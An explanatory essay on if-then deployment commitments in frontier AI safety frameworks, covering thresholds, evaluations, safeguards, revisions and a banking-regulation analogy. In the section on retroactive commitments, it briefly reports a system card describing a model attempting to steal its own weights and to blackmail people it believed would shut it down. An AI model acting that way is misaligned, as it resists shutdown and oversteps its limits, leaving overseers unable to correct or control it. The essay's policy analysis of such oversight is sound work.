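# Deployment rules tied to AI evaluation results: when they are reliable and how outsiders can check them

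## What a deployment rule tied to test results consists of

A deployment rule tied to test results states what a developer must do if testing shows that a model can do something dangerous, and it is usually written before the model exists. Such a rule is commonly called an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, or else delay the release or pause development. The developers that make these commitments build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Each developer publishes its commitments in a frontier safety framework. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

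These documents deal with extreme harm. The first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) addressed harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most frameworks cover a model's ability to help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automate AI research.

### A worked example

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, broke one such commitment into its parts in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He wrote the example himself because he wanted a version free of the commercial and legal concerns that shape corporate wording, though it overlaps with several companies' policies.

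He starts from the premise that a trained person on a modest budget may be able to produce some chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the training, and very few of those would want to use it that way. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. If a model could coach as well as the expert, anyone with access to the model would in effect have an expert coach.

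The "if" of the rule is a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers the rest of the rule. (Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire".) Here the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, so that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky roughly specifies a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He defines a substantial chance as, for instance, one above 10 percent, but leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. The figures matter because a model might fall short of the threshold if the person has six months but cross it if the person has two years. A capability threshold describes what the model can do, whereas a risk threshold limits the probability or size of the harm itself and is harder to measure.

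The next part of the rule is the test, a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. An experiment could settle Karnofsky's case by asking capable novices to make the weapon with a laboratory and the model, and comparing them with a group that has everything except the model. Nobody can run this experiment because it could produce a real weapon. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, and turn the transcripts into test questions. As of 2024, they most often just asked the model questions about chemistry and biology.

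Answering question sets of this sort is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly on them would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but one that does well might or might not make a good one. Evaluators therefore look mainly for a rule-out finding, which means there is enough evidence to conclude that the model is below the threshold. When they cannot reach one, they report that they "cannot rule out" the capability. For example, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

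A low score also means little if the testers did not try hard. A model that fails a task with one prompt may manage it with another prompt, further training or better tools. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that the evaluation nonprofit METR drafted for companies to adapt, sets the standard at the kind of effort a malicious person with the complete model and its code might make. A score can also overstate a model's ability if the model has memorised similar problems.

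A rule can include a safety buffer, a margin between the test result that triggers action and the capability people are worried about, because tests are approximate and models keep improving between them. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's first policy, which called for testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold buffer. The buffer was larger than the gap between tests so that a test should trigger action before the model reached that capability.

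The "then" part of the rule sets out the required safeguards, and Karnofsky's example has two. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting weapons advice from it. The developer may also store the model only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers produced by training, which are effectively the model. Neither safeguard is much use without the other. Anyone with a copy of the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and even perfect security for the weights wouldn't stop a user from persuading a public chatbot to help.

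Karnofsky's rule has a single step. Company frameworks usually have several, called tiers, each of which pairs a level of capability with the safeguards required at that level. Anthropic modelled its tiers, the AI Safety Levels, loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 1 covers systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous ability but are too unreliable to be of much practical help, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, in this tier. A model reaches Level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it shows a low level of autonomous ability. Anthropic left Level 4 blank and promised to define the tests for it before training any Level 3 model.

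OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced its scheme to two tiers. A model at the High tier could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical tier could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development.

A rule that covers only public release leaves out internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. During internal deployment, staff may misuse the model, outsiders may steal it, and a sufficiently autonomous model may cause harm even without customers. Anthropic's first policy therefore applied its deployment measures to both internal and external use, and separately required the company to secure a model's weights even if it possessed the model without deploying it.

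Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the final decision belongs to the company's leadership, who also answer for its commercial success. Under METR's stricter template, a committee and an outside organisation together determine which capabilities the company can rule out, and one named person is responsible for making sure that the tests happen and the safeguards keep up.

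The rule must also state what the developer will do if the safeguards are not ready. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may not deploy or even store a model with the dangerous ability until it can meet both requirements, which in practice probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities advanced faster than its ability to comply with the safeguards for the next level. Under METR's template, a developer that cannot confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its evaluation must stop further frontier development until it can.

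The last part is a clause on revision. Developers write these rules for models that nobody has built yet, so some of the details are bound to turn out wrong and need correcting. But a developer could use the same power to loosen a rule that constrains it. To address this, METR's template has a committee approve each change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and has the company publish the change along with a log of earlier versions. Under Anthropic (2023), only the company's board could change the policy, after consulting a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has revised its policy often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, the ninth version in under three years, and one of the nine was a complete rewrite.

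A rule may also allow revision in response to competitors. Karnofsky suggests that an early, voluntary commitment might contain an "escape clause" that releases the developer if someone who follows no such rule is close to building a more capable model. OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that circumstances have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

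Most of what the public learns about this comes from a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. (Anthropic's 2023 policy used the older term, model card.) The developer writes both the card and the deployment rule.

### How the rules spread

The idea came from METR, which in 2023 was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023, with advice from METR. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability as the parts of a good policy. METR presented such policies as a first step for companies and expected that voluntary commitments alone would not be enough.

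OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that the company would retest its models at every sixfold increase in training compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. As Karnofsky pointed out, the first version of Google DeepMind's framework described dangerous capability levels and safeguards but did not match them, leaving the company to choose the safeguards for each level case by case.

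On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks of their own by the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the commitments, includes a "then" promise that, in the extreme case, a company will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate".

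Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The twelve frameworks do not all contain the parts described above. By METR's count, all twelve provide for deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and their own revision. Nine have capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to full elicitation. Cohere's framework has no thresholds and no conditions for halting deployment or development. A company can therefore publish a frontier safety framework that contains no if-then commitment, and the parts most often missing are those that would require a company to test thoroughly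 or to halt deployment or development.

Legislators then adopted this approach. Anthropic (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as measures that require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks. Still, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that most risk management of this kind remained voluntary.

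### Compute limits, promises and approvals

People often confuse an if-then commitment with a compute limit. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once that number passes 10^25. Some experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) argued that compute is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify it. Others objected that developers can game such a limit and that it goes out of date quickly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adds that more compute does not necessarily mean more risk. A policy analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu urges the European Commission to consider thresholds based on other factors, including capability. Many if-then rules still use compute, but only to determine when the developer should test again. Capability is more closely tied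 to the danger than compute is, but it is much harder for outsiders to measure, which makes compliance harder to check.

A deployment rule also differs from a general promise to be careful. METR described the purpose of these policies as a move from "broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments". Almost any release is compatible with "We take safety seriously", but a company can be caught breaking a specific commitment such as "We will not release a model that reaches this level until these protections are in place", because a given release either meets that condition or does not.

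Under case-by-case approval, finally, someone reviews each finished model and its test results and decides what to do. This may produce good decisions, but nobody has committed to anything beforehand, and the decision comes when the developer most wants to launch. An if-then commitment settles the consequence in advance. Someone must still judge whether ambiguous results mean a threshold has been crossed, and a company that keeps wide discretion over that judgment has partly returned to case-by-case approval.

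### Two questions about any such rule

A deployment rule is reliable only if it takes effect when it should and the company then obeys it. It can fail if the threshold describes the wrong ability, the testers miss an ability the model has, the safeguards are too weak, or the company revises the rule instead of following it.

A commitment is checkable when an outsider can establish from evidence whether the company kept it. Outsiders can't do this for many published commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found the wording so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept their commitments. Bengio and colleagues also report a lack of evidence on how far companies meet their voluntary commitments.

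Anthropic's first year under its own policy shows how a rule's reliability can depend on details that outsiders cannot easily check. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Without its report, outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the last two lapses or disputing that judgment.

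## The argument for deciding in advance

Advocates of if-then commitments argue first that a rule written in advance should help a company withstand the commercial pressure it faces when a model is ready for release. They add that people who disagree about when danger will come can still agree on what to do if it does, that a known trigger gives teams time to prepare safeguards, and that a published rule gives outsiders something to compare the company's conduct with. Each of these claims faces serious objections. As a precedent, US bank regulators have worked under a rule of this form since the early 1990s.

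### Pressure at the time of release

By the time a developer has test results for a finished model, it has paid for the training, and customers and investors may be waiting. A delay costs the company money immediately, whereas the harm from a release is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky doubted that voluntary commitments could withstand the pressure to release in the long run.

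However, the people who decide at release know the most. They can examine the model, its test results and its safeguards, while whoever wrote the rule two years earlier had none of these. Advocates can reply that an if-then commitment leaves room for later evidence, since the company commits only to how it will respond to certain results. This works as long as the author of the rule knew which evidence would matter. If the danger comes from an ability that nobody thought to test for, the rule will not cover it, though the people deciding at release may still notice it.

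Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when someone makes it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, and it announces that it will not pay for dams there. But people know that once the houses are standing, the government will find it best to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. The government means well and its preferences never change, but it ends up worse off because it picks the best option at each moment and people can foresee that it will. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a policymaker can do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing freely each time.

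Something similar can happen inside an AI company. If staff expect management to waive a safeguard requirement rather than miss a launch, they have less reason to build the safeguards early. If the safeguards are not ready by the launch date, waiving the requirement really is the easiest option.

One remedy is precommitment, which means removing or penalising an option now to avoid taking it later. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), pointed out that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. For example, a buyer who can prove they cannot pay more than a certain price for a house may get it for that price. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), studied people who restrain their own later selves. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship has passed. The ship stays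 on course because the crew cannot hear the song and Ulysses cannot untie himself.

A company that writes its own policy can also change it. Karnofsky wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) when Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version whose development he had led. He expected some people to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", and he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. A defender of such policies can answer that a public revision is still more awkward for a company than a quiet exception, because anyone can compare the two versions. How much this restrains a company depends on its competitors and on who has to approve the change.

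The pressure can also affect the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold, since a company that must pause once that happens has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, this was one of the justifications for the new version of the policy. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Dropping those consequences removes the incentive, but it also removes most of the point of the rule. The alternative is to have the threshold judged by someone who would not lose anything from a delay.

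### Agreement on a condition

People who disagree widely about how soon AI could become dangerous can still support the same if-then commitment. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon. Someone who expects such a model next year will expect the commitment to produce strong safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, will expect the company to run some tests and carry on as before.

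But they may be agreeing only on the wording. When a model comes close to the threshold, their old disagreement can return as one about whether the model has crossed it. Karnofsky also accepts that the compromise will not satisfy everyone. Nobody can fully rule out a dangerous capability, so people who think the risk is huge and imminent may find any such framework too lax. Some others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh an innovation's harms and benefits in advance. Still, a dispute about one model's abilities is narrower than a dispute about the future of AI, and the parties can run more tests to settle it.

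Some people who want AI companies to pause have proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments. They ask what conditions a sensible person would have written down in 2020. One plausible condition is that developers should stop if a model appears to deceive people or to feign good behaviour. Models have since done so, and companies did not pause. For instance, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model attempting to steal its own weights and to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Anthropic judged that this was not a major new risk and released the model with some additional safeguards. Proponents of retroactive commitments argue that companies should act as if they had made the commitment in 2020, and halt development until safety researchers agree on what safeguards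 are needed and the companies have put them in place. They think companies should do this even if a model has only arguably met the condition, because a company should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

Nobody made these commitments, and with hindsight it is easy to choose conditions that models have already met. Researchers may also have learned something since 2020. A model might deceive people in an artificial test but be unable to do much damage outside it, in which case the condition was a poor one and a careful company would have revised it. But a company that simply wanted to release its model would also say the condition was poor. The retroactive argument still suggests that a condition can seem alarming in advance and ordinary once a model meets it. That is a reason to write down the condition along with the reasons for it, so that a company that later drops it has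 to explain which reason turned out to be wrong.

### Time to prepare and a standard to apply

Strong safeguards take much longer to build than most tests take to run. A company that knows its trigger can forecast when its models will reach it, and can hire and spend accordingly. Karnofsky's primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the Level 3 safeguards by the time it had Level 3 models. (Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses.) Newman and colleagues report a similar account from Google in 2025. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Google thought that a revised version might reach the full threshold within a few months. Google said that it had accelerated its work on safeguards in anticipation. Both examples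 fit the claim that a trigger helps with planning, but they come from the companies themselves, and neither company can show what it would have done without a rule.

A company might prepare for the wrong danger. Karnofsky admits that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet. He responds that many different dangers call for the same safeguards, most clearly strong security for model weights. This is less true of narrower safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, which would do little to stop a cyberattack.

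The remaining claim is that a stated rule gives outsiders a standard to apply. Employees at Anthropic seem to have seen their policy this way. In a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled that in almost every conversation, employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises not to push AI capabilities forward. They had called it an explicit commitment and said the reader should hold the company accountable to it.

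The company also writes the standard, however, and can make it easy to meet or too vague to fail. Newman and colleagues argue that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough", and they want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds. Until that happens, even a weak rule has some use, because critics can attack it before the company applies it to a model. To tell whether the company followed the rule, they need evidence of what it did, and much of that evidence stays inside the company.

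### When it pays to keep a rule

A simple calculation shows why this evidence matters so much. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real company. Suppose that a model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards are not ready, and the company considers only its own costs. Let D be the cost of delay, and H the harm that the company would itself bear if it released the model anyway. Let F be the penalty for a breach, and p the chance that anyone sees the breach. Keeping the rule costs the company D. Breaking it costs H plus the expected penalty, which is p times F. The company therefore keeps its rule if

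D ≤ H + pF

With D = 16, H = 10 and F = 20, the condition is 16 ≤ 10 + 20p, so p must be at least 0.3. If outsiders would notice only one breach in ten, the company loses 12 by breaking the rule and 16 by keeping it. At that rate of detection, the penalty would have to rise from 20 to 60 to give the company a reason to obey.

If a rival's launch raised the cost of delay, D, to 25, the probability of being caught, p, would have to be at least 0.75 for the company to follow the rule. If D rose above 30, the company would break the rule even if it were certain to be caught, unless the penalty were heavier.

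H includes only the company's own share of the harm. An accident that does thousands of units of harm to society might do only ten to the company, and the smaller the company's share, the more its compliance depends on detection and penalties. The penalty can be a fine or the loss of customers, staff or legislators' trust. A vague rule lowers p even when outsiders can see everything, because they will not agree on whether the company broke it.

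The model leaves out some employees' refusal to break a safety rule, however much the company stood to lose. It also leaves out the company's option of loosening the rule first, which avoids an open breach and may carry a penalty much lower than F. Nobody knows the real values of the model's quantities in advance.

### The case for discretion

A fixed rule may require the wrong thing if the future is poorly understood. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares AI with industries where risk management is mature. US nuclear regulators quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core. Drug regulators generally require studies that measure a drug's effects on indicators chosen beforehand. Nobody can yet do the same for an AI model that helps to make weapons, because no such model exists to study and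 there are no past incidents from which to estimate a frequency. Karnofsky thinks that well-grounded answers may be impossible until models that clearly pose the risk exist, and that mature practices could take decades to develop.

Some people conclude from this that AI development should wait for the science, and others that regulation should wait. Karnofsky finds both options unappealing and unrealistic given how long the wait could be. He would have companies publish rules early, even if the rules are vague and poorly justified, and then test and revise them. Technology companies already treat their products this way, and he describes early if-then commitments as a kind of "minimum viable product". Google DeepMind called its first framework exploratory, and OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative. Karnofsky suggests that critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on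 how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. By his account, there had been few public revisions as of December 2024. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

This is a good answer to people who demand rigour that no one can yet supply. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument for precommitment, because a rule that a company expects to rewrite will do little to restrain it when a launch is at stake. The number of revisions is also a poor measure of progress, since Anthropic's frequent revisions would score well whether they had tightened the policy or loosened it. Karnofsky's other test, whether a company resolves the questions it has listed as open, is harder to pass without doing the work.

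### Prompt corrective action

US bank regulators have tried both discretion and fixed triggers, so their record offers some evidence on how rules of this kind perform. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators could largely decide when to step in at a failing bank, and they often did so late. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for a "tripwire" system. GAO's *Bank Supervision* found that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases, and that banks with capital problems were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available.

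Congress passed such a system the same year, under the name prompt corrective action, mainly to prevent losses to the federal fund that insures deposits. Its trigger is a bank's capital, roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. A bank normally counts as undercapitalised if its total capital falls below 8 percent of its assets, weighted for risk, and it must then produce a plan to restore its capital. Regulators must impose harsher measures as capital falls further. When a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, they must generally close it within 90 days.

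The system had an easy first fifteen years before the financial crisis, and no banks failed between June 2004 and January 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) traced the 569 banks that became undercapitalised between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, each causing a loss to the insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rule. Of the 299 banks that triggered it but did not fail, 223 were still in difficulty at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved, mostly through mergers, and 30 were in reasonable health.

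The rule also seems to have done little to reduce losses when banks failed. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets at failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1 percent at those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, losses were between 1 and 3 percentage points lower at banks that had gone through the process, a difference that could have been due to chance. One of the two groups had only 25 banks, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

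GAO's main explanation was that capital is a lagging indicator, which usually falls only after bad loans and poor management have done much of their damage. John Dugan, who supervised national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, made the same point in a farewell speech. According to American Banker's *Dugan Wants a Review of PCA Regime*, he said that 45 national banks had failed since the beginning of 2008, and that nearly all of them had been significantly above the "well-capitalized" level a year before failing. Capital could also fall too quickly for a procedure that worked in stages. Nearly half of the failing banks in GAO's study had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

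Earlier signals were available. GAO found that a large rise in a bank's problem loans (one standard deviation) increased its chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 percent to 7.8 percent. In *Fixing prompt corrective action* (2016), the economist Paul Kupiec recommends a measure that compares a bank's capital and reserves with its bad assets as an early warning. In *Clock's Running Out to Fix Prompt Corrective Action*, he cites a study which estimated that losses to the insurance fund in the crisis would have been more than 25 percent lower if regulators had closed banks within 90 days of this measure falling below 2 percent. Kupiec thinks that the existing rule clearly does not work and that the government should reform or abolish it.

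Regulators already had discretion to act before capital fell and often did not use it, so this record is not a case for going back to discretion. GAO found that regulators had put 82.5 percent of 252 failed banks on a watch list within two years of failure, typically 631 days ahead. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of three agencies, similarly found that regulators had generally carried out the mandatory steps, and that these had limited their leniency toward failing banks. Regulators still found it hard to curb risky behaviour while it was profitable, and an AI company faces the same pressure at a launch.

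The rule had some benefits that GAO's comparison of losses would not show. Regulators said it helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to hold off. They also said banks often kept more capital than the rule required, to stay clear of the trigger. A bank that avoided trouble this way would not appear among the failures. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, and the Federal Reserve objected that GAO had studied an exceptionally bad period. GAO answered that the rule matters most in such periods.

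Regulators raised the capital thresholds in 2013 but, according to GAO, did not add triggers based on anything else. The same weakness showed up ten years later at two much larger banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023 at an estimated cost to the fund of $22.5 billion. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the main capital ratio at the end of 2022 was 12 percent for Silicon Valley Bank's parent company and 10 percent for Signature, well above what the rules required. Since 2018, examiners had been raising concerns about both banks' ability to meet withdrawals. The Federal Reserve started an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed. The FDIC took action against Signature one day before the bank closed.

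Federal Reserve officials defended their flexible procedures, saying that more specific criteria could leave examiners little room for judgment when new risks emerged. FDIC officials saw some merit in extra triggers, but warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. GAO cited a Bank for International Settlements report that proposed using rules to set a minimum and discretion to handle what the rules miss.

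Congress gave regulators a second tool in 1991, for problems other than capital, but in 1994 it let them decide how and when to use it. The Federal Reserve told GAO that it had not used this tool to escalate its concerns, and the FDIC had done so only three times since January 2018. GAO has asked Congress to make such triggers mandatory. GAO reported that, as of February 2026, Congress had not acted.

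Bank regulators used a trigger based on a number that every bank had to report each quarter, an advantage AI evaluators lack, yet it still came too late for hundreds of banks. A capability threshold should in principle give an earlier warning, since a model has to be capable of harm before anyone can use it to do harm. But a company only learns of the capability when it tests for it, and late testing or poor elicitation can use up the time the warning was supposed to provide. A safety buffer helps by making the developer act on earlier signs of danger, but it will also hold back some models that would have done no harm, just as a more sensitive trigger for banks catches more healthy banks as well as more failing ones.

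## Thresholds and the decisions they govern

The trigger in a frontier safety framework is usually a description of what a model can do, and people can disagree about whether a particular model fits it. US bank regulators instead used a ratio, for which two accountants with the same books would get roughly the same figure. AI companies also differ in what they restrict at the same threshold, which might be a model's further training, its use by the company's own staff, or only its public release.

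### Risk, capability and early warning

Regulators in other dangerous industries already use risk thresholds, which limit the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI threshold might require that a model raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points.

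A capability threshold leaves out how many people would misuse the model's ability and how much damage they would do.

An alert threshold is set a little below a capability threshold to give early warning. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), reaching it means that a model may reach the capability threshold before the company's next full assessment. Staff then work out how close the model is and write a response plan. If they conclude that the model is still far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This makes sense if the alert threshold was too sensitive, but it also allows a company to respond to an alert by moving the threshold that triggered it.

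OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly uses indicative thresholds, which are scores on automated tests that the company picks in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Before deciding whether the model has crossed it, the company also applies "holistic judgment" to the rest of the evidence.

### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think companies should use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to actual harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company also uses the risk model to identify which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit. When assessing a finished AI model,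 the company relies mainly on the capability threshold.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. The figures are illustrative. Let N be the number of people who seriously attempt a biological attack each year, u the amount by which the model raises each person's chance of success, and s the share of attempts in which safeguards stop the model from helping. The expected number of extra successful attacks per year is

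N × u × (1 − s)

Suppose the limit is 0.001 extra attacks per year, or one every thousand years, and that 50 people try each year. Without safeguards, u can be at most 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000. If safeguards block 90 percent of attempts, u can be ten times higher.

Karnofsky's example of a capability threshold was a model that gives a novice a better than 10 percent chance of carrying out a successful attack. Without a safety buffer, a rule with that threshold would require no special safeguards for a model that raised the chance from almost nothing to 9 percent. If 50 people tried each year, four or five would succeed. The 10 percent figure therefore makes sense only if hardly anyone tries or the buffer is very wide. A capability threshold always depends on assumptions like these, even if the company hasn't written them down.

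The main objection is that nobody knows the numbers. If N were 500 instead of 50, the permitted u would fall by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable. They add that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that setting one requires difficult trade-offs between harms and benefits. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

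One argument for risk thresholds is that a limit set beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. The company can also replace a safeguard that turns out to be useless without changing the limit. It could still choose a convenient limit, but if it had to publish that limit, critics could dispute it.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind. The current frameworks are not much clearer. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs into hundreds of billions of dollars, but it sets no maximum probability for such harm and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind requires risk to be at an "acceptable level".

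### The current wordings

The table below compares the latest thresholds from three companies. Anthropic issued its version on 8 July 2026 and Google DeepMind on 17 April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the wording of Google DeepMind's thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. OpenAI's version dates from 15 April 2025. It was still in use in November 2026, when the company rated a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

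| Company | Threshold | What the model can do | Words open to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Removes limits on the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating entire attacks on fairly well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Given tools but no human help, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits; or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | "many", "hardened", "novel" |
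| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Gives significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and then using, potentially catastrophic weapons | "significantly", "serious potential" |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | "functionally substitute" |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or AI progress doubles, probably because of automation | "plausible", "substantially attributable" |
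| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "low to medium resourced", "severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber attacks | Helps with high-impact attacks on a severe scale | "high impact", "severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation (exploratory) | Can change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | "systematically and substantially" |
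| Google DeepMind | AI research, acceleration | Has already made AI progress much faster than in the past | "substantially" |
| Google DeepMind | AI research, automation | Can do all the work of a Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | "any team", "approximately comparable" |

A good test of a threshold is whether two informed people with the same evidence would classify a model the same way. They usually would if the model is far below the threshold, but they are more likely to disagree about a model near it, where the decision matters most.

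The word "many" in OpenAI's definition of its Critical level is open to interpretation. If a model could break into 12 of 40 well-defended critical systems, one reviewer might count twelve as "many", while another might point to the 28 systems that held. The phrase "without human intervention" is firmer, because reviewers can check the logs for human help. But OpenAI loosened it to "without a person guiding each step" in the plain-language explanation in *Path to Astra*, which announced the first model to reach Critical. A model that needed two hints during a long attack would meet the second description but arguably not the first. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already singled out the cyber thresholds as a worry in 2025.

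Anthropic's threshold for known weapons depends on the word "significantly". If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, it makes success ten times as likely but adds less than one percentage point, so its help could count as significant in relative terms but not in absolute terms.

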